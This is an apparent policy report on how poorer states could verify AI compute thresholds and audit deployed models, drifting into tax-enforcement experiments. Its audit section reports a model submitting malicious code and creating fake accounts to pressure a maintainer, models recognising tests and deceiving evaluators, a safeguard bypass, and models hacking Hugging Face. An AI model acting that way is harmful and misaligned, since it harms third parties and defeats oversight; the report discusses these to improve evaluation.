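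In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single small study, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better. On this evidence, satellites would find the 45 MW site but probably not the 4.5 MW one. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one above 10 MW.

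If the operator rents out its chips, its customer records are more informative than any of these. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates this source as usable now and describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. In the worked example, 10^25 FLOP comes to about 6.9 million H100-hours, so a ministry could ask providers to report any customer who passes 700,000 H100-hours. The records miss companies that own their chips and customers who split their work among several providers.

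### Knowing what a cluster computed

A government that finds a 4.5 MW cluster knows what the cluster could do, but not whether it is training a model, answering the public's questions with a finished one, or simulating the weather. Power readings alone cannot distinguish these uses. Ansari reports that software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator was cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

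*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the problem in two. A verifier has to check that large clusters are used as their operators declare, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

For known data centres, much of the work is bookkeeping, known as compute accounting. Suppose an operator has 5,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, these chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough to cross the EU threshold. If inspectors can confirm, without seeing a model, that 60% of the chip-hours were used to serve customers, the unexplained remainder is about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But another 90 days with the same gap would bring the unexplained total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the accounts have to cover as long a period as a training run might last, and every site that the same company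 could combine.

Confirmation is the weak point, because an operator's own log is easy to produce but hard to check. Most of the technical proposals are meant to replace that log with something better.

### The verification proposals

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AI governance programme by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. It proposes installing simple monitoring devices in data centres. It also proposes building a data centre that all sides have inspected and trust, where computers could check confidential material without revealing it. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, and that armies and intelligence agencies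 use the same kinds of system.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The human layers need little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Operators could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have solved a long list of problems.

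Ansari rated the readiness of twenty hardware-related methods and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. The ratings are one author's reading of the literature, not the judgement of an expert panel, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that most methods need years of research. The least sophisticated method is the exception, since inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there.

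| Method | When usable | Who could run it | What the host state provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and billing records | Now | The host, or the regulator in the provider's home country | A law that compels disclosure |
| Counting chips on site | Now | A foreign or international team | Right of entry |
| Whistleblower scheme | Now | A shared body | Legal protection for staff |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Soon | The chip maker or a shared body | A duty on operators to take part |
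| Re-running part of a declared training run | After more research | A jointly trusted data centre abroad | A duty on operators to keep records |
| Traffic taps and power sensors | After more research | International technicians | Access for installation and repair |
| Metering inside the chip | In six to eight years or more | The chip maker and a shared body | A rule against unmetered chips |

The timings follow Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. The last two columns are inferences from where the work would take place.

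Locating chips by signal delay looks like the best value for a poor country. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. A shared body could run the network for every member. Each ministry would then receive a list of the chips in its territory without sending inspectors, though the list would not show what the chips had been used for.

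Metering inside the chip would fill that gap, but it is years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, then another four years before enough chips have it. Experts also disagree about whether such hardware can work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports views ranging from an estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to the belief that it is impossible.

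With the best foreign help available today, a low-capacity state could find out how many chips a known site has, who rented them and for how long. In many cases this would show that nobody there could have crossed the threshold. If the spare chip-hours were enough for a violation, the state would have to rely on the operator's records and whatever its employees are willing to disclose.

### When the host is weak but honest

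Most of these designs are meant to catch a capable government that is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart suggest imagining the United States and China checking each other, and they leave less capable adversaries to future work. Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against states determined to hide a violation. A government in a poor country that hosts one foreign-owned data centre may have nothing to hide, but it can't tell whether the owner is honest.

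The government can therefore invite inspectors in and order the operator to give them access. It has fewer military secrets in the building, so it may not need the elaborate equipment that lets rivals check each other without revealing anything. If the likely cheat is a company, protections on the chips have to make cheating cost more than compliance, but they don't have to withstand a state laboratory taking the chips apart. In Ansari's analysis, commercial actors mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing chip features such as signed firmware can largely address.

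Other problems get worse, and the verification literature covers them much less. The operator may pay its junior engineers more than the ministry pays its director. It may be the utility's biggest customer, so a minister who wants the investment may overrule the inspector. Officials may accept the operator's chip count because nobody in the ministry has seen the inside of a server. Even when a foreign team counts the chips, it can't make the host government act on the result.

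The adversary may again be a capable government if another state rents the site, directly or through a company. A weak host then has little chance of detecting the deception by itself, so the proposals' pessimistic assumptions apply even though the inspection takes place in a poor country.

Borrowed verification also has a political drawback, because the features that let a chip report its location could also let someone abroad switch it off. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, since a few producing states, above all the United States, would hold that power. A location check without a remote off switch would be easier to accept, and a low-capacity state would lose little by insisting that the treaty text separate the two.

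### Where the large clusters are

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. All other countries share the remaining 10%, including rich, well-administered ones such as Japan and the larger EU states, so the share in low-capacity states must be small.

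These percentages measure computing power, not the number of sites, so there could still be a fair number of modest clusters elsewhere. They also describe existing machines and don't predict where companies will build next. A country with cheap electricity and a government eager for investment could get its first large cluster in the time it takes to build a power line and a warehouse. The host government should be among the first to know, since the developer will probably ask it for land, power or a tax exemption. The government has the most bargaining power at that point and could make reporting duties a condition of the deal.

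Concentration also helps by making new chips easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten divide compute control into three parts: stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think the search for hidden chips fails first as clusters shrink. But if someone tracks every new chip from the factory, the search is only necessary once, when the agreement starts. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. The tracking would take place at these companies, and a country at the far end of the supply chain would receive a list of deliveries to check. Scher and Thiergart also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

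This would save a low-capacity state more work than anything else in the proposals, because it replaces a national search with a stock check. It depends entirely on the producing states cooperating, which is doubtful for now because the American government objects to international control.

### Do falling costs and rented chips make the threshold meaningless?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that the link between training compute and danger is weakening as algorithms improve and as developers build on existing models or use large models to train small ones. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that a finished model can become more capable if it uses more computation on each answer, and that the EU's threshold does not account for this. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might require only 10^24 in one that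 makes many attempts.

Lowering the threshold, the obvious remedy, makes it much harder to check. At 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs about 320 H100s drawing 450 kilowatts, or 18 Rubin chips at 8-bit precision. Koopmanschap and Barten list a proposed treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, less than a small supermarket. No customs office or electricity company in a poor country could find them, and one in a rich country probably couldn't either.

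Better chips have a similar effect even if the threshold stays the same, because they allow training runs above it at sites that satellites may miss. A 10 MW site, the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with H100s. With Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, it could reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, twice the Californian and Korean thresholds.

Developers may also be able to spread one training run across many places. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, according to research that Ansari cites, though it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the frontier. Ansari describes the scholar Mueller's position as the strongest sceptical one. Mueller sees AI computing as just distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over all distributed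 computing.

These arguments show that a fixed threshold cannot mark the line between safe and dangerous models. They are weaker against using a threshold as a first filter, since the most capable models at any given time still come from very large training runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari also accepts thresholds for that purpose. A low-capacity state should prefer a high threshold, because it could verify compliance with one of 10^26 or 10^27 but not with one of 10^24.

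Rented compute raises a different objection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can avoid some hardware checks by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. How serious this is depends on who rents what, and where:

- A foreign developer rents chips in the low-capacity state. The operator is within the state's reach and holds the customer records, so officials can demand them.
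- A local developer rents chips abroad. Officials can ask it for the invoices, which show the type of chip and the hours used. Multiplying these by the chip's speed and a plausible utilisation gives an upper estimate in a few minutes.
- The developer and the chips are both abroad. The state has no host obligation, and all it can do is impose conditions on the finished model when it enters the local market.

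Invoices can be incomplete, and a customer who uses several providers may look small to each of them. Providers and regulators can remedy this by sharing information, which a low-capacity state can ask for but can't organise alone. The UN board describes a system that would help, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider would check the notification before releasing the chips. The providers would then do most of the work, and a small ministry would mainly need to receive copies.

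### The minimum for this duty

For a country without a large cluster, monitoring a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a part-time job for one or two officials. Once or twice a year, they would check the utility's list of customers above 1 MW, import records for AI servers, and new applications for large grid connections. A site just below 1 MW would need more than a year to reach 10^26 FLOP with Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, so a search every six months leaves time to react. The same site could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks, and the utility's list would be of little use there without customer records or a chip registry.

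A country that hosts a large cluster needs a permanent team. Judging by the tasks, four people could be enough: an electrical engineer, someone who has run a computing cluster, a lawyer, and an official to keep the records and deal with other governments. They need to know the number and type of chips at each site, monthly electricity use, chip-hours for each large customer, and the developer's compute estimate and the method behind it. The only equipment they need is a spreadsheet and secure storage for commercial secrets. They can borrow inspectors for the chip count, satellite images for the search, and specialists for any dispute about what the chips computed.

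Foreign experts cannot supply legal powers, so those have to come from domestic law. The law has to cover the data centre's operator as well as the developer, because the two are often different companies and the operator may be the only one in the country. Officials need the right to demand records, enter the site with foreign experts, stop the operator from deleting logs, and share confidential information with regulators abroad. They also need a penalty that matters to the operator. Most governments can threaten to suspend an operating licence or cut off the electricity, and either would stop the cluster from earning money. Cutting off the electricity does not work against a site with its own generators, so the ministry should settle the terms of the licence before the first chips arrive.

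## What existing evaluators need to audit a deployed model

Counting chips can show that a company had enough computing power to train a frontier model, but finding out whether the finished model will help a fraudster or break into a hospital's computers requires testing it. Few institutions do this regularly, so their staff, money, legal powers and access are the best guide to what testing takes.

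### Four working evaluators

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand technical documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It can also make a company take a model off the European market.

The Office's staff is small for such a list. It has 145 people in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had put the safety team at 36. The Commission has asked for another 38 posts in the 2027 budget. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and advise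 national authorities too, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Act also lets the Office appoint independent experts to conduct evaluations on its behalf.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute often tests models before their release, but it is a research organisation and cannot compel developers to cooperate. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a government speaker telling the House of Lords that the institute gets early access because developers respect it.

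METR is a California non-profit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. It is funded mainly by donations and does not charge developers for evaluations, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. It could read the model's full reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about the training in writing. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI had to approve the published text.

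Singapore, with about six million people, gave the job of evaluating AI to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million for broader work on trustworthy technology. Singapore is rich, so its spending is a poor guide for most small states. India has a much lower income per head and spreads its institute's projects among universities that already employ researchers.

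| Evaluator | People and money | Power over developers | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, 38 of them on AI safety | Can demand documents and model access, order changes and fine | Legal request |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | None | Agreements with developers |
| METR | Non-profit, mainly funded by donations | None | Agreements with developers |
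| Singapore's institute | University centre, founded with S$50 million | None | Agreements, and models anyone can download |

The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU's safety team, but a developer can refuse it access. The AI Office can insist on access but has fewer people to use it. A low-capacity state would usually start with neither the staff nor the power to insist on access.

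### An audit, step by step

Suppose Kenya's communications regulator is worried about fraud. Millions of Kenyans keep money in mobile money accounts, and a chatbot sold in the country might write messages that trick them into giving away their PINs.

The regulator has to turn this worry into a question it can test, such as how often a chatbot writes a usable scam message when someone asks for one in Swahili. Nobody can test whether a chatbot is safe in general. The regulator should also choose a question whose answer it could act on. In this case, it could warn the public, ask phone companies to filter such messages, or press the developer for a fix.

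Since the chatbot is on sale, an ordinary account gives enough access. However, the developer may forbid this kind of testing in its terms of use and close the account of anyone who sends hundreds of requests for scam messages. The regulator therefore needs either the developer's consent or a law that protects official testers. It should also record the model's version and the date, because developers update their models often and a result may not hold for the next version.

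Much of the software is free, including Inspect, the British institute's set of tools for running evaluations. Good test questions are harder to get. *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* (Naliaka, 2026) reports the UN scientific panel's findings that frontier models now get almost perfect scores on a growing number of standard tests and that evaluators increasingly keep their data private. A test library built in London is also unlikely to include this month's scams in Nairobi, so people who handle fraud complaints there should write the prompts.

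Running the test takes a few hours. The software should open a new conversation for each prompt, so that one reply can't influence the next, and save every reply. Testing this way is safe enough with a chatbot that only writes text, but riskier with agents, which can act on other people's computers.

In July 2026, during the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), but the institute then had to do extensive work on its test environments and monitoring. If this can happen to a team with over 100 specialists, a ministry with three engineers should not test hacking agents alone.

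Two Swahili speakers then read each reply and follow written rules to mark it as a refusal, a useless attempt or a usable scam. If they disagree, a third reader decides. An AI model could mark the replies faster, but someone would have to compare its marks with those of Swahili speakers.

Even a high failure rate would not prove that the chatbot makes fraud worse, because fraudsters may get equally good messages from a free model or write their own. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, after the US government learned of a way around the safeguards on the company's Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A careful regulator would therefore run the same prompts on a rival model, although this doubles the number of replies to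 mark.

### What each kind of access can establish

The Kenyan test is a black-box test. An auditor could learn other things from internal access to the model or from the developer's records.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box test | An account, prompts and people to mark replies | That the product fails in a certain way, and roughly how often on similar prompts | What the model could do without its filters, and why it failed |
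| Test with internal access | The developer's consent or a legal order, secure facilities and machine-learning specialists | What the model can do without safeguards, and some causes of its behaviour | How it behaves in situations nobody tested |
| Review of safety records | A legal power to demand documents, and experienced readers | What the developer tested and decided, and whether it followed its own rules | Whether the tests were good and the records complete |

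A single harmful reply proves that a product has a fault, so a small team with only black-box access can embarrass a large company. Showing that a danger is absent is much harder. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the model may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have blocked the answer. In the second case, the danger returns as soon as someone gets around the filter.

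With internal access, an auditor can test a version without filters, read the model's intermediate reasoning or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. This work is labor-intensive even for specialists. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic and several outside groups, including the US government and the British institute, spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. At about 1,700 working hours a year, even 3,000 hours would occupy one person for nearly two years. The testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. That result is consistent with the narrower method reported to the US government in June, because failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't rule out narrower ones.

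Records can cover things no outside test would reveal, such as how the company protects its model from theft or what happened in an internal trial. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's SB 53 also relies on records, and Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that the law gives public bodies the power to check companies' claims. But even California will need more people and organisations able to check them.

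For a low-capacity state, records are probably the best value of the three if the developer has already written them for someone else. A company that has answered an EU questionnaire can send a copy to Kenya's government at almost no cost. A Kenyan official may not be able to tell whether a biological test was well designed, but could notice that nobody tested the model in Swahili, or that the company released it before the test results came in.

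### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the Kenyan regulator sends 300 prompts and gets no usable scam message. If the chatbot really fails on a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent tries is

(1 − *p*)^300

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a 300-prompt test has a 4.9% chance of finding no failures, and less if the rate is higher. A regulator that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no failures, dividing three by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit as the full formula. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

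If one of the 300 prompts produces a scam, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The regulator should then report that figure rather than drop the failed prompt or add prompts until the result looks better.

If the regulator writes 30 scam requests and makes ten slightly different versions of each, all ten versions of a request may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the regulator has only 30 independent prompts, and the limit is about 10%. If readers overlook one usable scam in five, the regulator needs 375 prompts to support the same 1% claim.

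Most of the cost is people's time. Suppose a fraud specialist takes 20 minutes to write each prompt, two readers each take three minutes to mark the reply, and each person costs $20 an hour. Labor then costs about $8.67 per prompt. If a prompt and its reply together use 2,000 tokens, at an average price of $30 per million, the tokens cost $0.06.

| | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100 hours, $2,000 | 1,000 hours, $20,000 |
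| Running the model | $18 | $180 |
| Marking | 30 hours, $600 | 300 hours, $6,000 |
| Total | about $2,600 | about $26,000 |

These prices are assumptions, but even if the model cost ten times as much to run, labor would still make up more than 90% of the total cost. The regulator also has to pay the engineer who sets up the software.

Agents cost much more to test. If each attempt at a long task uses five million tokens at an average of $5 per million, 300 attempts cost $7,500, and someone also has to build a realistic but isolated computer network for the agent to work in. An evaluator may be able to afford only a few dozen attempts, which would support a much weaker statistical claim.

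If Kenyans sent the chatbot 20,000 such requests a day, a 1% limit on failures would still allow 200 scam messages a day. A fraudster can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one usable message. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts is still nearly 10%. A low average failure rate therefore gives little assurance when a single success could cause the harm, as with instructions for a weapon.

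### When the model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that the model responds to test prompts as it does to any others. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted, so more laboratory tests would have produced more passes. If a model similarly behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation, 3,000 clean replies are no better evidence of its behaviour with real users than 300.

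Naliaka reports that the UN panel found frontier models can recognise when they are being tested and deceive their testers. Small black-box tests have an advantage here, because a model may find it hard to tell test scam requests sent from an ordinary account from real ones. An elaborate test of whether an agent would sabotage its owner is much more likely to look artificial.

A model's belief that it is being tested can also make bad behaviour hard to interpret. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.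 The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

So a regulator should not accept "it knew it was only a test" as a complete answer from a developer. To judge a better answer, the regulator would need access to the model's reasoning and people who know how far to trust that reasoning. Few low-capacity states have either, but they can collect evidence from outside the test. If Kenyan phone companies passed on the scam messages their customers report, the regulator could look for signs that the chatbot had written them. This would catch only harms that leave a trace, and only after they had happened.

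### Tests in Swahili and other languages

Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of evaluation institutes in November 2024 so that they would not each have to build the same tests. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya was the only African founding member.

In February 2025, the network ran a joint exercise led by Singapore. Participants tested two models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about subjects such as privacy, crime and attempts to get around safeguards, and had both an AI model and human readers mark the replies. The network reported that the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied by language and type of harm. The participants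 also concluded that translations have to fit the local culture and that human readers need clearer instructions.

Kenya also took part in a later exercise on agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests well, so the exercise is better evidence that a Kenyan team can contribute to shared work than that any particular model is safe.

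A small institute may do this kind of work better than a large one. A London team could hire Swahili speakers, but it would still need to learn which phone companies people trust, what a real payment message looks like and which slang a fraudster would use. Someone at a Kenyan bank's complaints desk already knows these things. Passing in English doesn't mean a model would pass in Swahili, so each language needs its own 300 prompts to support the 1% claim. Kenya has more than 40 languages, and no foreign evaluator is likely to test most of them.

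The results would also be useful abroad, because if a safeguard fails in Swahili, someone in another country can translate a dangerous request into Swahili and translate the reply back. Kenya could offer its language tests to wealthier institutes in return for their findings on biological or hacking risks, which it can't investigate itself. Uuk reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has called for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely, and this exchange would be a cheap way to begin.

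### Access as a separate limit

Skilled evaluators still need access to the model and enough time to test it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, after previously allowing several months. Even in the simple Kenyan example, marking the 3,000 replies would take 300 hours, or about a working week for eight people. If the developer allowed only five working days, a team of two would have to cut the test by about three quarters.

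Governments also depend on companies for information. According to Naliaka, the UN panel found that developers design most of the evaluation methods and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. A regulator may therefore understand a report but be unable to tell which tests the company left out.

A developer's home government can restrict access further. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

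The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic then made Fable 5 available worldwide again, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

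Being a close ally with a capable administration did not help the Netherlands. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026), the responsible state secretary told parliament that the government had no advance notice of the shutdown and that no European developer had a model of a similar level. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers in June, but they would probably have made little difference. A developer that receives an American order to cut off foreigners and a European order to let them in must disobey one of them, and most of the leading developers are American.

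The British institute had similar trouble in September, though without a formal ban. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute early access, although American evaluators had it. The British government pointed out that only the week before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

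Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, that three weeks later the White House asked both companies to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra appear to conflict with that policy, unless American officials had finished testing the model first.

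For a foreign regulator, September's arrangement was in one way worse than June's ban. The ban cut off the public and the evaluators at the same time, so for two weeks there was little local use to supervise. In September, the companies launched new models while the most experienced foreign evaluator was still waiting for early access. The institute could presumably buy an account after the launch and run black-box tests, but by then it could no longer find a fault before the public did.

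A state without influence in Washington or San Francisco should plan on having no access to models before release. It can still test models that are on sale, and it can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, and an evaluator with suitable hardware can examine its internal workings. Aerdts told the Dutch parliament that open models were coming close to the most advanced ones. That makes them good practice for a new institute, and they are also worth testing because local companies and criminals can download them too. But the results don't necessarily apply to closed models.

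### Why the EU put the work in one place

According to the AI Act's preamble, legislators put the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models to make the best use of centralised expertise. Giving each of the 27 member states a safety team as large as the AI Office's would take more than 1,000 specialists in total. A developer would also have to answer 27 sets of questions about the same model.

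The member states' record on easier tasks supports the choice. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to 高. EU legislators have since centralised supervision further through amendments in force since 27 July 2026. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. National authorities still supervise most other systems, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that enforcement will also depend on whether governments give those authorities enough resources.

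The AI Office has been criticised despite pooling. Chloé Touzet of the safety group SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet also thinks the first three to six months will set the tone for years. If the 38 people in the safety team split their time equally among ten developers, each developer would get fewer than four.

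Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such rapid change, Uuk reports. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, says the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July. He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reports.

The criticism that the AI Office is slow seems only partly fair. It got its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests three weeks later. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it learn of incidents before a company publishes anything. The extra staff planned for 2027 would help with the workload, but Benifei's complaint is about information, and a larger team would still have been relying on the same blog post.

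A group of poorer states could divide the work as the EU does, but on a smaller scale. For example, the members of a regional bloc could share one team of testers and leave each government to decide what to do with the results. But the AI Office's influence also rests on access to a market that few developers want to lose. A pooled office for several small markets would have the expertise but might still struggle to get answers from developers.

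### The minimum for this duty

The minimum depends on which risk the state wants to check. For ordinary harms in local languages, such as fraud or dangerous medical advice, three people could start the work: an engineer to run the software, someone trained in statistics, and a lawyer who also deals with the developers. They would borrow subject specialists from other agencies and pay native speakers by the hour. Under the assumptions in the Kenyan example, four tests a year, each in three languages with 300 prompts per language, would cost about $31,000 on top of the three salaries. The team would need a few ordinary computers, paid accounts and secure storage.

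Low-capacity states should not try to test on their own whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. That work needs rare specialists, sealed test environments and usually internal access. The British institute is a rough guide to how much a government has to spend to do it well. A smaller state can instead rely on another institute's assessment, as many medicines regulators do. It needs one or two people who can read such an assessment critically. They should ask which version the evaluators tested, how long they had, whether they could see the model's reasoning, which languages they used and who paid them.

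The legal requirements are much the same in both cases. Officials need the right to demand the safety records that a developer has already given to other regulators, a representative of the developer to send the demand to, and a penalty for false answers. They also need permission to receive confidential results from abroad and must be legally bound to keep them secret, because no foreign institute will share findings about a dangerous model with an office that might leak them. The law should also protect official testers who break a developer's terms of use in good faith. Otherwise, the developer could end the audit by closing the testers' account.

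## Field experiments on tax collection and inspection in weak states

A penalty for false answers works only if companies expect to pay it. Frontier AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured whether companies expect this, but economists have studied the same problem in understaffed tax offices and pollution boards. Unlike surveys of laws, the best of these studies provide evidence of cause and effect. The government treated firms chosen by lottery differently from the rest, so a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the treatment.

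### When cheating pays

A firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a company can save $100,000 by skipping a required safety test, and the regulator catches and fines one such company in twenty. The fine then has to exceed $2 million for the test to be the cheaper choice.

The one-in-twenty chance of punishment is the product of several probabilities. If officials inspect 20% of companies, notice half of the violations there and collect half of the fines they impose, the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Inspecting twice as many companies would raise it to 10%. Collecting every fine would have the same effect and might require only a better lawyer.

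The largest fines in the laws with compute thresholds would deter very different amounts of cheating:

| Law | Largest fine | Gain it deters if 10% of cheats pay | Gain it deters if all cheats pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover | $600 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 | $1 million |
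| South Korea's AI Basic Act | about $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

If a developer expected to earn $50 million by breaking the rules, only the European fine would deter it. Real companies also worry about their reputation and about annoying officials they will meet again, so they probably comply more often than the formula predicts.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal 2017) starts from a standard model of tax evasion in which an evader who is caught pays the missing tax plus a penalty. If the penalty equals the missing tax, evasion is profitable on average unless the chance of punishment is at least 50%. Most tax offices could not audit half of all firms every year, so they look for other people who know what a firm has sold.

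### Chile and the paper trail

Value-added tax (VAT) gives buyers a reason to report on sellers. In Chile, a firm pays 19% of the difference between its sales and its purchases. When a bakery buys flour for $100, it wants a receipt, which takes $19 off its tax bill. The same receipt is evidence that the mill owes $19 on the sale. The customer who buys the bread has no use for a receipt, so this record-keeping stops at the final sale.

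For *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) worked with the Chilean tax authority to test whether this trail deters evasion. Starting in December 2008, the authority wrote to 102,031 randomly chosen firms to tell them it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter.

Median VAT payments rose by about 12% soon after the letters arrived, and by 7.6% on average over the first four months. The effect disappeared after about 15 months. Letters that appealed to firms' civic spirit or described the authority's website had no clear effect on median payments, so the firms were reacting to the threat of an audit and not just to receiving an official letter.

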